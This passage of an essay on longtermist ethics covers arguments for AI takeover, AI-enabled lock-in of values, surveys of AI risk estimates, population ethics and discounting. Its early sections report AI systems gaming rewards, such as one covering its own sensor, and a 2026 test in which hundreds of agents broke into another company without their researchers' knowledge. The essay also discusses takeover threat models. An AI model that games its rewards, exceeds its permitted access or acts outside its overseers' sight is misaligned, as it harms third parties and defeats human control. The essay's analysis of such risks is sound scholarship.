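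Defenders of the argument reply that training may not give AI systems such scruples. In one experiment, a system rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head so that it could not see any. In another, a system trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that training will often produce slightly wrong goals, but points out that these systems were very simple. He told GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad is also unpersuaded by mathematical results from Alexander Turner and colleagues, on which most goals, in a technical sense, favour keeping options open, because keeping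 one's own options open falls far short of taking control of everyone else's.

Thorstad is right about the gap between the three claims. His evidence from GPT-4o is weaker, because a system can describe good conduct and still behave badly when given a task. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's researchers did not know this was happening, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Insider.gr (2026). The incident suggests that systems able to discuss ethics fluently will still override other people's interests in pursuit of a goal. But it was far from a bid for permanent power, and people could still investigate and respond. Thorstad has shown that the leading arguments he examines for expecting an AI takeover leave out a step, but not that takeover is unlikely.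 A reader who finds both sides' arguments incomplete has little reason to put the risk near zero.

### Locking in a regime or a set of values

If people do learn to make AI systems pursue exactly the goals they choose, a different danger is that those goals could become locked in. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it possible to build institutions that keep the same values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define lock-in as an event after which only a few outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the long-run future that could previously have turned out in many ways.

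Past regimes have all been temporary. Finnveden and colleagues examine what brought governments down and ask whether the same causes could bring down an institution that ran on AI.

| Cause of change | Historical example | Why it might stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and copies can replace any that fail |
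| New technology | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | A dominant power could keep any newcomer from catching up |
| Rebellion | Soldiers and security forces have joined or allowed coups | Automated forces would not depend on human supporters |

Permanent lock-in requires all of these causes to fail together, and removing just one might achieve little. For example, Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that dictators would stay in power only four years longer on average if nobody aged.

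It also requires that the institution's goals survive intact. Computers can already store information with almost no errors by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them agree on. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at some point, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. Copies stored in distant places would survive local disasters. An institution could also preserve whole AI minds and consult them about cases its founders never foresaw, whereas nobody can consult the people who wrote an ancient constitution.

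Keeping an AI system's motives fixed as it learns is much harder than storing data. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting old versions of the system for important decisions, or polling many versions with different experiences, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out every source of drift. Preventing drift would be easier for an institution willing to halt philosophy, science and economic growth, which is one reason they are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth. They think it is more likely than not that a society could be kept stable for trillions of years, leaving aside encounters with alien civilizations.

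Even if a permanent institution is feasible, it may not be likely. It would need military and economic dominance, and Finnveden and colleagues regard agreement between rival powers as a much greater obstacle than cost. People might also decline to build anything that they could not later change. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century in history, and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". However, a government could become permanent without anyone having planned it at the outset, by making itself secure for a few decades and then for a few centuries.

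A group can use AI to lock in its values only if the systems reliably do what the group wants, whereas humans lose control to AI because the systems don't. Progress on alignment therefore lowers the risk of losing control but could raise the risk of lock-in. Some lasting arrangements, such as a permanent ban on slavery, would be welcome. Whether such arrangements are possible is a separate question from how much effort should go into shaping them.

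### How large are the risks?

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with one in ten from AI alone. The table compares this with later estimates.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | 100 years | 1 in 6 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2.13% |
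| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | Median 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Open-ended | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, late 2024 | The same | Open-ended | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts, late 2025 | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
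| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |

Ord's numbers are personal judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". *Critical review of The Precipice* questions whether this century is as dangerous as he believes, and points out that his total depends heavily on his estimate for AI. If we remove the one in ten for AI and treat the causes as independent, his total falls from one in six to about one in 13.

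The figures for 2022 come from a tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. On AI, the specialists' median estimate was more than five times the superforecasters'. Specialists know the technology better, but they may have entered their field because they were already worried about it. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The tournament ended in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

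The group AI Impacts conducted the two surveys of AI researchers by writing to people who had published in leading journals and conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, says that 10 per cent responded, that the analysis included 1,580 researchers, and that the answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when fairly few of them change their minds.

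The numbers in the table describe different events, so comparing them is risky. The experts surveyed in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could count an event as a catastrophe if it cost $100 billion and killed nobody, or if it killed one person in 8,000. Extinction would kill thousands of times more people than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, considers a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, which could still leave about 7.5 billion people alive. The question for AI researchers covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

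Estimates of extinction risk also differ in their time limits and conditions. After an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, several others in the field published their own estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50 per cent, with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI's estimate of 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams could still put the overall risk much lower if he expects governments to act.

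Survey results also depend on who responds. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend. According to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by paying respondents and disguising the topic in its invitations. Those measures cannot help when a sceptic opens the survey and then leaves, as Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, did. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

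Wording can change the answers a lot, even among the same people. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, which is almost the same achievement, they gave 2098, 56 years later. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This suggests that asking directly about extinction brings it to mind, although a person can put a risk at 10 per cent and still worry more about something else without contradiction.

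In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI in interviews on a popular podcast. Optimists and pessimists mostly accepted the same current facts but differed on causes and forecasts, so better surveys would not remove the disagreement. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, expects people to develop countermeasures as problems appear. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks that a failure of control would allow no second attempt. They disagree partly about whether such a failure could be reversed, which nobody can settle by counting past cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of the probability of catastrophe as below 0.01 per cent and Yampolskiy's as 99.9 per cent.

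Some critics say such numbers are not science. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. Nobody could check a forecast of extinction after the event, but people can test related forecasts, such as how soon AI will reach a given ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel collects such forecasts and tracks their accuracy. Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to distrust precise percentages, but not a reason to think the risk is low. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* in International Business Times Australia.

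The argument for reducing permanent risks holds under much of this uncertainty. The 0.1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe that Greaves and MacAskill assumed is a hundredth of the researchers' latest median estimate. Even if the risk is 0.01 per cent, the top of LeCun's range, and a hundred trillion future lives are at stake, $1 billion of safety work that removed one 40,000th of the risk would save as many expected lives as $1 billion spent on bednets.

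## Does the argument depend on counting people who may never exist?

Nearly all the lives in these calculations belong to people who will exist only if humanity survives. A bednet saves a child who already exists, whereas preventing extinction saves the people alive at the time and also allows a vast number of others to exist. Philosophers have not settled whether it would be a loss if those others never existed, a question that belongs to population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people.

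Multigenerational harms raise a different question because they have victims. We can care about the people who will live under a tyranny or drink poisoned water without believing that extra lives make the world better.

### Two views of three disasters

Suppose humanity dies out in 2100, or a world tyranny lasts a thousand years, or a pollutant sickens people for five generations and then breaks down. At ten billion people a century, about 100 billion would live under the tyranny and about 15 billion would live with the pollutant.

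On the *total view*, an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it, so extra happy lives add value. If the tyranny made each life half as good, it would be as bad as losing 50 billion good lives. Extinction would be 2,000 times worse if a hundred trillion lives were still to come. The total view treats the quality of lives and their number as interchangeable. In a review of a book by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, Greaves assumes 10¹⁶ future people and considers lowering everyone's well-being by 0.00001 per cent. She calculates that this would be roughly as bad as raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001 per cent, and that either would be about as bad as wiping out a tenth of the population over the next century.

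The same interchangeability leads to the *repugnant conclusion* that for any population of people with very good lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Many people reject the total view for this reason.

On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, cites a slogan from the philosopher Jan Narveson, on which we should want people to have happy lives but need not care whether extra happy people come into existence. Extinction would then be terrible for those it killed, but the absence of their descendants would be bad for nobody. Sidgwick thought it would be a great crime if humanity died out because everyone freely stopped having children, but on a person-affecting view there might be nothing wrong with it.

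| Disaster | Total view | Person-affecting view, if the same people would exist either way |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction in 2100 | By far the worst, because it prevents all later happy lives | Bad for the people it kills, and for nobody else |
| Tyranny for a thousand years | Bad for 100 billion people, but far less bad than extinction | Bad for 100 billion people, and perhaps the worst of the three |
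| Poisoned environment for five generations | Bad for 15 billion people | Bad for 15 billion people |

### The non-identity problem

In practice, any policy with widespread and lasting effects leads, within several centuries, to an almost entirely different population than would have existed without it, as *How to neglect the long term* (Wilkinson, 2023) explains. Each person comes from a particular sperm and egg, so a policy that changes when couples meet or conceive also changes which children they have. The differences spread as those children have children of their own.

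Parfit's best-known example is a community that must choose whether to deplete certain resources or conserve them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries, because people have to find substitutes for what their ancestors used up. Suppose life after Depletion is still worth living. A woman who lives four centuries after the choice cannot complain that it made her worse off, since under Conservation she would never have existed. The *non-identity problem* is that Depletion therefore seems better for some people and worse for nobody, yet most people think it is the wrong choice.

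A harm to later generations raises the problem only if the choice that causes it also affects who exists. In *The Further Future*, Parfit gives the example of the Risky Policy, which leads to a catastrophe two centuries later that injures people who would never have existed without the policy. He contrasts this with a nuclear technician's choice that leads to a similar catastrophe but doesn't affect who exists, so its victims would have existed anyway.

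Parfit thought both kinds of choice were equally bad, according to the course notes *Derek Parfit, Energy Policy and the Further Future*. He concluded that the correct theory of beneficence "will not take a person-affecting form", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* reports. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* (2020) quotes a passage in which he wonders whether people discussing policy should pretend that Depletion is against the interests of later people. He knew this was false but worried that the truth would make people care less about the further future.

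*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) distinguishes between narrow and wide person-affecting views. On a narrow view, all that matters is how each particular person fares. The harm a tyranny does to people alive when it begins therefore counts, but the harm to their distant descendants counts only if those descendants' lives are so bad that they would have been better off never existing. On a wide view, it is also worse if the people who come to exist have worse lives than the different people who could have existed in their place. Only a wide view preserves the verdicts in the table when different outcomes contain different people.

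Wilkinson shows what people must give up to hold a narrow view. In the version of his example below, with names added, 1 means a great life, 0 means an okay life that is still worth living, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Ann | Bea | Cal | Dev | Eve | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| B | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| C | – | 1 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

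Ann is alive now and the others would live later. Moving from A to B makes Ann worse off but replaces two okay later lives with two great ones. Suppose B's three levels of well-being went to Ann, Bea and Cal, so that Ann and Bea have great lives and Cal has an okay one. If it doesn't matter who has which life, this new outcome is exactly as good as B. It is also better than A, because the same three people exist in both, Bea gains and nobody loses. So B must be better than A.

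A defender of the narrow view will reply that it does matter who has which life. But if we compare two outcomes only by how well off the person they have in common is, the ranking is circular: A is better than B for Ann, B is better than C for Dev, and C is better than A for Bea. One way to avoid this is to say that we cannot compare outcomes that contain different people, but then we could not criticise any policy for its effects on the distant future, however terrible those effects were.

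Wilkinson extends his proofs to futures that are both better and more populous by assuming that an extra person with an extremely good life never makes an outcome worse. But all the outcomes he compares contain some future people, so although the proofs are a strong reason to care how well later generations live, they do not show that having later generations is better than having none.

### The asymmetry

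Many people who see no duty to create happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones. On this view, called *the asymmetry*, the misery in a life is a reason not to create it, but the happiness in a life is not a reason to create it. Thomas explains the view's appeal in terms of complaints. A person whose life is miserable can complain that we created them, but if we don't create a happy person, nobody exists to complain.

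Applied strictly, this reasoning favours extinction. Thomas imagines Adam, who stands for the present generation and has a well-being of 10 whatever happens. Adam can remain alone or be followed by Eve and Cain, whose lives would be good, and Abel, whose life would be slightly bad, at −1. Abel would have a complaint about existing, but nobody would have one if Adam remained alone. Any long future will contain some people like Abel, so the same reasoning implies that we should prevent it.

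Thomas does not find this compelling. He uses the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. The good lives of Eve and Cain may justify creating all three successors even if they cannot require it.

In another of Thomas's cases, all three successors would have good lives, but creating them would lower Adam's well-being from 10 to 9. This is wrong on a "hard" view and permissible on a "soft" one. On a hard view, it would also be wrong to make the present generation even slightly worse off overall just so that later generations can exist, whereas on a soft view people may accept that loss but don't have to.

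Thomas sketches a view that is both wide and hard. It compares two outcomes by adding up three things:

- the effect on people who exist in both;
- the difference in well-being between the people who exist in only one outcome, counting equal numbers on each side;
- any negative well-being among the surplus people in the larger population.

One view in population ethics gives no weight to happy surplus people, the extra people who exist only because one outcome has a larger population than another. If humanity's survival means a future of mostly happy lives, this view opposes extinction only for the sake of people who exist either way. But in a choice between a free world and a tyranny with equally large populations, no one is surplus, so the view counts everyone's well-being in full.

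Neutrality about happy lives also has difficulties. The philosopher Kieran Setiya argues that longtermists' calculations are mistaken because extra lives do not in themselves make the world better. Steele replies that neutrality has stranger consequences than he allows. Suppose two people have well-being 2 and 3, and we could add a third person whose well-being would be either 4 or 5. If adding a person left the value of the world the same, it would not matter which we chose, yet 5 is clearly better than 4. Defenders of neutrality therefore say that the larger and smaller populations are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

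This kind of neutrality can cancel out real losses. If two people have well-being levels of 3 and 4, adding a third person at 1 is neutral. Changing the levels to 3, 3 and 3 is then an improvement, because total well-being is higher and more equally distributed. The result cannot be worse than the starting point, even though one of the original people has dropped from 4 to 3. Neutrality can cancel out gains in the same way. Steele applies this to Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and extinction. Neutrality removes the large gap between the war and extinction, as Setiya wants, but it plausibly also makes peace and extinction incommensurable, so we could no longer say that peace is better.

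Thomas's view avoids this result, since peace is far better than extinction for the present generation. He has to accept, though, that what we ought to choose may not be transitive. We might have to choose X over Y and Y over Z, but not X over Z. These problems do not refute neutrality, but they make it a much less simple way to avoid the total view than Setiya suggests.

### How much of the original case survives?

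In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill concede that favoring extinction-risk reduction over the best near-term spending may require controversial views about population. They reply that a good future could also be lost without extinction. Advanced AI might take over, or help an authoritarian government entrench itself. A large population might exist whether or not this happened, and our choices would affect how good or bad those lives were. That matters on the total view, on wide person-affecting views, and even if the future is likely to contain more misery than happiness. Greaves and colleagues add the example of climate change, which could make later generations poorer indefinitely without ending humanity.

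The reply saves the thesis but loses most of the original examples. At their estimated rates, $1 billion would save about 40 of the people now alive if it bought more asteroid detection like the early NASA survey, and about 15 if it strengthened health systems against pandemics. Bednets would save 250,000. For AI, the figure is about 83,000, assuming that every catastrophe would kill everyone now alive. (Whether people today would still find such spending worthwhile for their own safety is a separate question.)

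Spending on AI does far better if we also count the quality of later lives. The original estimate of 100 lives per $100 assumes a hundred trillion future people and covers only catastrophes at least as bad as extinction. If one in ten of those catastrophes left a large population alive in terrible conditions, the figure for those cases alone would be 10 lives per $100, still 400 times as good as bednets. Spending on AI would do more good than bednets as long as such cases made up more than one in 4,000 of the catastrophes.

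This margin depends on the bad future lasting a million years. If it lasted only a thousand, the estimate would fall from 10 lives per $100 to 0.01, less than half the estimate for bednets. It would match bednets at about 2,500 years. The reply to person-affecting views therefore depends even more heavily on lock-in than the original argument did.

It also matters who would be living in these futures. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that an AI system in control of the world might want a huge workforce, almost all of it other AI systems, which could be conscious. But the estimate of a hundred trillion lives gives no weight to digital minds. On that estimate, an AI takeover that eliminated humans would count as extinction, and the reply would cover only cases where humans live on under AI or authoritarian control. Greaves and MacAskill give no separate probability for those cases. Their assumption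 about what $1 billion achieves may not apply to those cases, since research that makes AI systems obey their owners could help a dictator who owns them.

On a narrow view, most of the reply fails because the later people would be different people. But someone who holds a narrow view can still object to a future whose inhabitants would be better off never having existed. Thomas concludes that a great many versions of the asymmetry support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives. Someone who accepts the asymmetry therefore has much more reason to prevent a permanent and cruel tyranny than to track asteroids.

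### Reasons that do not depend on adding up lives

In the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *2015 Lectures* (2015), Scheffler argued that our existing values and attachments give us powerful reasons, independent of beneficence, to want the chain of generations to continue. He thinks the usual focus on duty and sympathy leaves out much of why people care about the future. His book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) describes four kinds of such reasons.

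Reasons of *interest* arise because the value of many of our activities depends on people living after us. For example, research on a disease that may take a century to cure would have much less point if humanity were about to end. Reasons of *love* come from attachment to humanity itself, and reasons of *valuation* from attachment to things that would disappear with it, such as singing, friendship and jokes. Reasons of *reciprocity* arise because later generations depend on us for their existence and living conditions, and we depend on them for part of the value of our lives.

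Greaves doubts that these reasons offer an alternative to the utilitarian account. She argues that saying we love humanity mostly restates that we care about its future and does not explain why we should. If reasons of interest are self-interested, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to stress them when the happiness of quadrillions is at stake. Scheffler denies that they are purely self-interested and says we have an interest in later generations partly because they matter to us. Greaves replies that reasons of interest then add little to the other reasons. She also questions whether it is healthy to need successors in order to value what we do now.

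Her criticism is strong against the claim that Scheffler has found a new foundation for ethics. It matters less to someone who rejects the total view and wants to know whether they still have a reason to oppose extinction, because they have one if they care about unfinished work or about humanity.

Unfinished traditions provide a related reason. Scientists, musicians and reformers take over work that others began and expect someone to continue it. Extinction would end all these traditions, many before they had achieved what their founders hoped for. Parfit's "ideal goods" include future achievements, but this reason also depends on what people have already started. It can apply even if humanity survives, since a tyranny that banned free inquiry for a thousand years could destroy a scientific tradition as thoroughly as extinction would. A poisoned environment would usually do less damage to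 such traditions.

Scheffler says that what matters to us is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue". Crocker (2021) doubts that the causal link matters so much and argues that we would care about successors for Scheffler's reasons even if they were connected to us in very unfamiliar ways. If Crocker is right, our work could still have a point if, for example, people grown from stored embryos took it up after a long gap.

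None of these reasons grows in proportion to the number of future lives. For example, a medical researcher needs successors for the decades or centuries that a cure may take, but a further million years of human history would add little to that reason.

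## Should harms to later generations count for less?

Someone can accept that later generations matter and still think that harms to them should count for less than the same harms today. Over long periods, small differences in the yearly discount rate greatly change how much those harms count. The table shows how many deaths today would count the same as a billion deaths at a later date.

| Yearly discount rate | A billion deaths in 100 years | In 500 years | In 1,000 years |
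|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 52 million | 380 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 370 million | 6.9 million | 48,000 |
| 0.1% | 905 million | 607 million | 368 million |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a billion deaths more than about 700 years from now count for less than one death today. Governments routinely use rates near 3 per cent when deciding whether to build projects such as railways, but those rates combine several reasons for discounting, some of which have nothing to do with deaths.

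### The Ramsey rule

Economists often calculate a discount rate from the Ramsey rule, a formula that follows from Ramsey's 1928 article on saving but does not appear in it. The discount rate is the value of r at which a society would be no better or worse off if it gave up $1 of consumption this year for 1 + r dollars next year. Next year's dollar can be less valuable than this year's for two reasons.

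One is that the society will probably be richer. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each 1 per cent of growth lowers the value of an extra dollar by η per cent, then next year's dollar is worth about ηg less. The Greek letter η (eta) stands for the rate at which extra consumption loses value. When η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and when η is 2, it does a quarter as much. The society may also give next year's well-being less weight because it comes later, at a rate δ (delta). The exchange then breaks even when

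1 = (1 + r)(1 + g)^(−η) / (1 + δ)

For small rates, this is very nearly

r = δ + ηg

With δ at 0.5 per cent, η at 1 and g at 2 per cent, the discount rate is 2.5 per cent.

The growth term, ηg, applies to money because a dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, whenever they live. If a catastrophe made later people poorer than us, g would be negative, and a dollar would do more good for them than for us. The term doesn't apply to deaths, because dying young is no smaller a loss for someone rich. For this reason, the *Green Book*, the British government's manual for judging public spending, has discounted risks to life and health at 1.5 per cent, without the growth term, while using 3.5 per cent for most other things.

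Even δ often combines two things, pure time preference and the chance that nobody will be there. The economist Nicholas Stern, in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, set δ at 0.1 per cent a year, solely to account for the risk of human extinction. At that rate, there is a 61 per cent chance that people will still exist in 500 years. On that reading, the 607 million in the table is the expected number of deaths from a disaster that would kill a billion of them, with each death given full weight. Even this rate is high as an estimate of extinction risk. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, note that if it were right for today, a person would be more likely to die in the extinction of humanity than in a car crash.

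Parfit preferred to count such risks directly among the probabilities of each outcome and to leave the discount rate out of it. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, defends discounting for risk against him, and Beard and Kaczmarek regard the dispute as largely one of terminology. But the rate should include only the background risk that a decision cannot change. An agency deciding whether to prevent an extinction cannot treat the chance of that same extinction as a reason to care less about the people it would save. (Danger that continues afterwards also limits what preventing one catastrophe achieves, which is a separate problem.)

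### The case against pure time preference

Once a discount rate accounts separately for economic growth and the risk of extinction, only pure time preference remains, which gives harms less weight simply because they happen later. Sidgwick and Ramsey both rejected it. In a rare defence of it, *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) concedes that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss his view out of hand.

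The economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit argued in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) that the usual reasons for caring less about later effects concern something other than time. For example, forecasts about the distant future are often wrong, but that is a reason to give less weight to any doubtful forecast, including one about next year. Physicists can predict how radioactive a lump of plutonium will be in 500 years more confidently than anyone can predict next year's oil price.

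Another common reason is that invested money grows, so later injuries cost less to compensate. At 3 per cent a year, $52,000 would grow to about $1 million in a century. But this does not make the injury any less bad. The reason also applies only if somebody sets up the fund and somebody is alive to receive the money, so it does not apply to extinction.

Parfit compared time with distance. Nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts by some percentage for each yard they are away from us, and he saw as little justification for doing so for each year. The political philosopher Simon Caney, whom Lloyd quotes, appeals to impartiality. He thinks a person's date of birth is as arbitrary a reason for governments to favour them as race, gender or class.

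A constant rate also has odd results when applied to the past. In *The Precipice*, Ord observes that at 1 per cent a year, a single day of Tutankhamun's life would be worth more than the entire lives of everyone alive today. A defender of discounting can reply that Tutankhamun's contemporaries had special reasons to care about him that don't make his life more valuable than ours. Anyone who replies this way gives up the idea that earlier lives are worth more in themselves, as do the more recent defenders of pure time preference.

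### Savings, kinship and shared burdens

The economists Tjalling Koopmans, in the 1960s, and later Kenneth Arrow raised a more practical objection, that without pure time preference the present generation would owe almost everything to its successors. In Arrow's version, which Beard and Kaczmarek quote, only the first generation can make a certain investment, and each unit it gives up produces a small benefit every year for ever. These benefits eventually outweigh any finite loss, so any sacrifice short of the generation's whole income is worth making, and a larger one would be better still. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

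In 2007 the economist Partha Dasgupta calculated how much people would have to save for later generations. He assumed a simple economy in which capital earns 4 per cent a year for ever and neither population nor technology changes. The best share of income to save is then (r − δ)/(ηr), where r is the return on capital. With Stern's values of 0.1 per cent for δ and 1 for η, people should save 97.5 per cent of what they produce.

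We can also avoid this result without changing δ. The share falls to 49 per cent if η is 2 and to about 33 per cent if η is 3. It falls further if technology improves by itself, since later people will then be richer without our savings. Parfit replied that the argument shows only that no generation has to sacrifice too much, and we can say so directly. A discount rate also lowers the weight of later deaths that we could prevent with almost no sacrifice. Spending on existential risk is about 0.001 per cent of world output, far less than the sacrifice that worried Arrow.

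Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* bases pure time preference on partiality. Parents may care more about their own child than about a stranger's. An individual cannot use this partiality to favour unrelated strangers who live sooner over those who live later. But Mogensen argues that the present generation as a whole may care most about the next one, because its members are our children, and less about later ones, which are more and more distantly related to us. He accepts that this preference ultimately depends on distance in the family tree, not distance in time.

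Mogensen discusses Parfit's objection that partiality gives no reason to discount grave harms. A mother may pay for her daughter's piano lessons instead of helping a stranger's child, but she may not poison the stranger's child so that her daughter can have a piano. Building a dangerous technology for our own benefit looks more like the poisoning. Lloyd replies that special ties also strengthen the duty not to harm, since most people think sacrificing a friend must save more lives to be justified than sacrificing a stranger. That seems right, but owing friends extra protection does not make harming strangers a minor matter.

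Partiality may also be too mild to change much over a few centuries. Suppose we may give each generation 90 per cent of the weight of the one before, and a generation lasts 25 years. People living in 500 years then get about 12 per cent of full weight, and a billion deaths among them count as about 122 million. But over a million years, the same discount would leave people with almost no weight. Parfit thought that any discount for special relations must level off above zero, because we owe something even to complete strangers.

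Lloyd defends pure time preference without relying on kinship, wealth or risk. He imagines someone who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 people in seventy years. She can disarm only one. Many people Lloyd has asked say she should save the 5,000, although surveys of the public give mixed results. Ramsey blamed such preferences on weak imagination, but Lloyd answers that 5,000 strangers today are no easier to picture than 6,000 strangers in seventy years, especially if little changes in between.

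Lloyd explains this by claiming that people who live at about the same time share a moral burden. Nobody can have a duty to change the past, so people can have duties only about events they can still influence. The woman in the bunker and the people of the nearer town can all influence most of what happens over the next seventy years, but by the time the later town is in danger, its people can do nothing about those years. Lloyd compares this shared burden to friendship or nationality and claims that it strengthens the duty to rescue. He also uses it to answer Parfit's comparison with distance. Two people who need rescuing at the same date share the same amount of our future, however far apart they live, provided that we can reach them both.

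Lloyd's explanation is harder to accept than the verdict on the missiles. He admits that he does not yet know how best to define the degree of overlap between what two people can influence. If the future we can affect lasts for millions of years, seventy years are a tiny part of it, and the overlap hardly changes. Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that sharing a burden creates special duties. They imagine George, who can rescue either his daughter or his ex-wife from a fire. He and his ex-wife share the duty to care for their children, but he should obviously save his daughter. Lloyd avoids this case by counting what people could influence and ignoring the duties they actually have. Beard and Kaczmarek ask why the mere possibility of influence should matter.

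The bunker case also supports only a low discount rate. Saving the 5,000 is right at any constant rate above 0.26 per cent a year, and at 0.26 per cent a billion deaths in 500 years still count for as much as 272 million today. Lloyd rejects constant rates because under any such rate one death today would outweigh a billion deaths far enough in the future, which he calls extremely implausible. He thinks deaths count for less the later they occur, but never less than some level above zero.

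A floor makes plans unstable. Suppose a small disaster is due in 300 years and a larger one in 370. Today both have a weight close to the floor, so we should plan to prevent the larger one. In three centuries, the smaller disaster will be imminent, and people may have a stronger duty to prevent that one. Lloyd accepts this and compares it to a man who endows a museum for his wife, an archaeologist, knowing that after her death he will marry a cancer researcher and owe more to his new wife's work. On this view, a government looking after buried waste might have a moral reason to bind its successors to a plan that they would have a moral reason to abandon.

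### When the right rate is uncertain

None of these arguments settles the discount rate, and disagreement about growth and investment returns makes it more uncertain. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that when the rate is uncertain, the distant future should be discounted at close to the lowest rate that might be right. He averaged the weights that the possible rates produce, instead of the rates themselves. The table shows the present value of a benefit worth $1,000 when it arrives, if rates of 1 per cent and 5 per cent are equally likely.

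| Years until the benefit | Value at 1% | Value at 5% | Average value | Single rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905 | $614 | $760 | 2.8% |
| 100 | $370 | $8 | $189 | 1.7% |
| 500 | $6.91 | Almost nothing | $3.45 | 1.1% |

If the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent, we can average the weights that the two rates give to a future harm. After a few centuries, the 5 per cent rate adds almost nothing to that average, so the 1 per cent rate almost entirely determines it. If we discount deaths this way, a billion deaths in 500 years count as much as 3.5 million today. Using the average rate of 3 per cent would give 380, about 9,000 times fewer.

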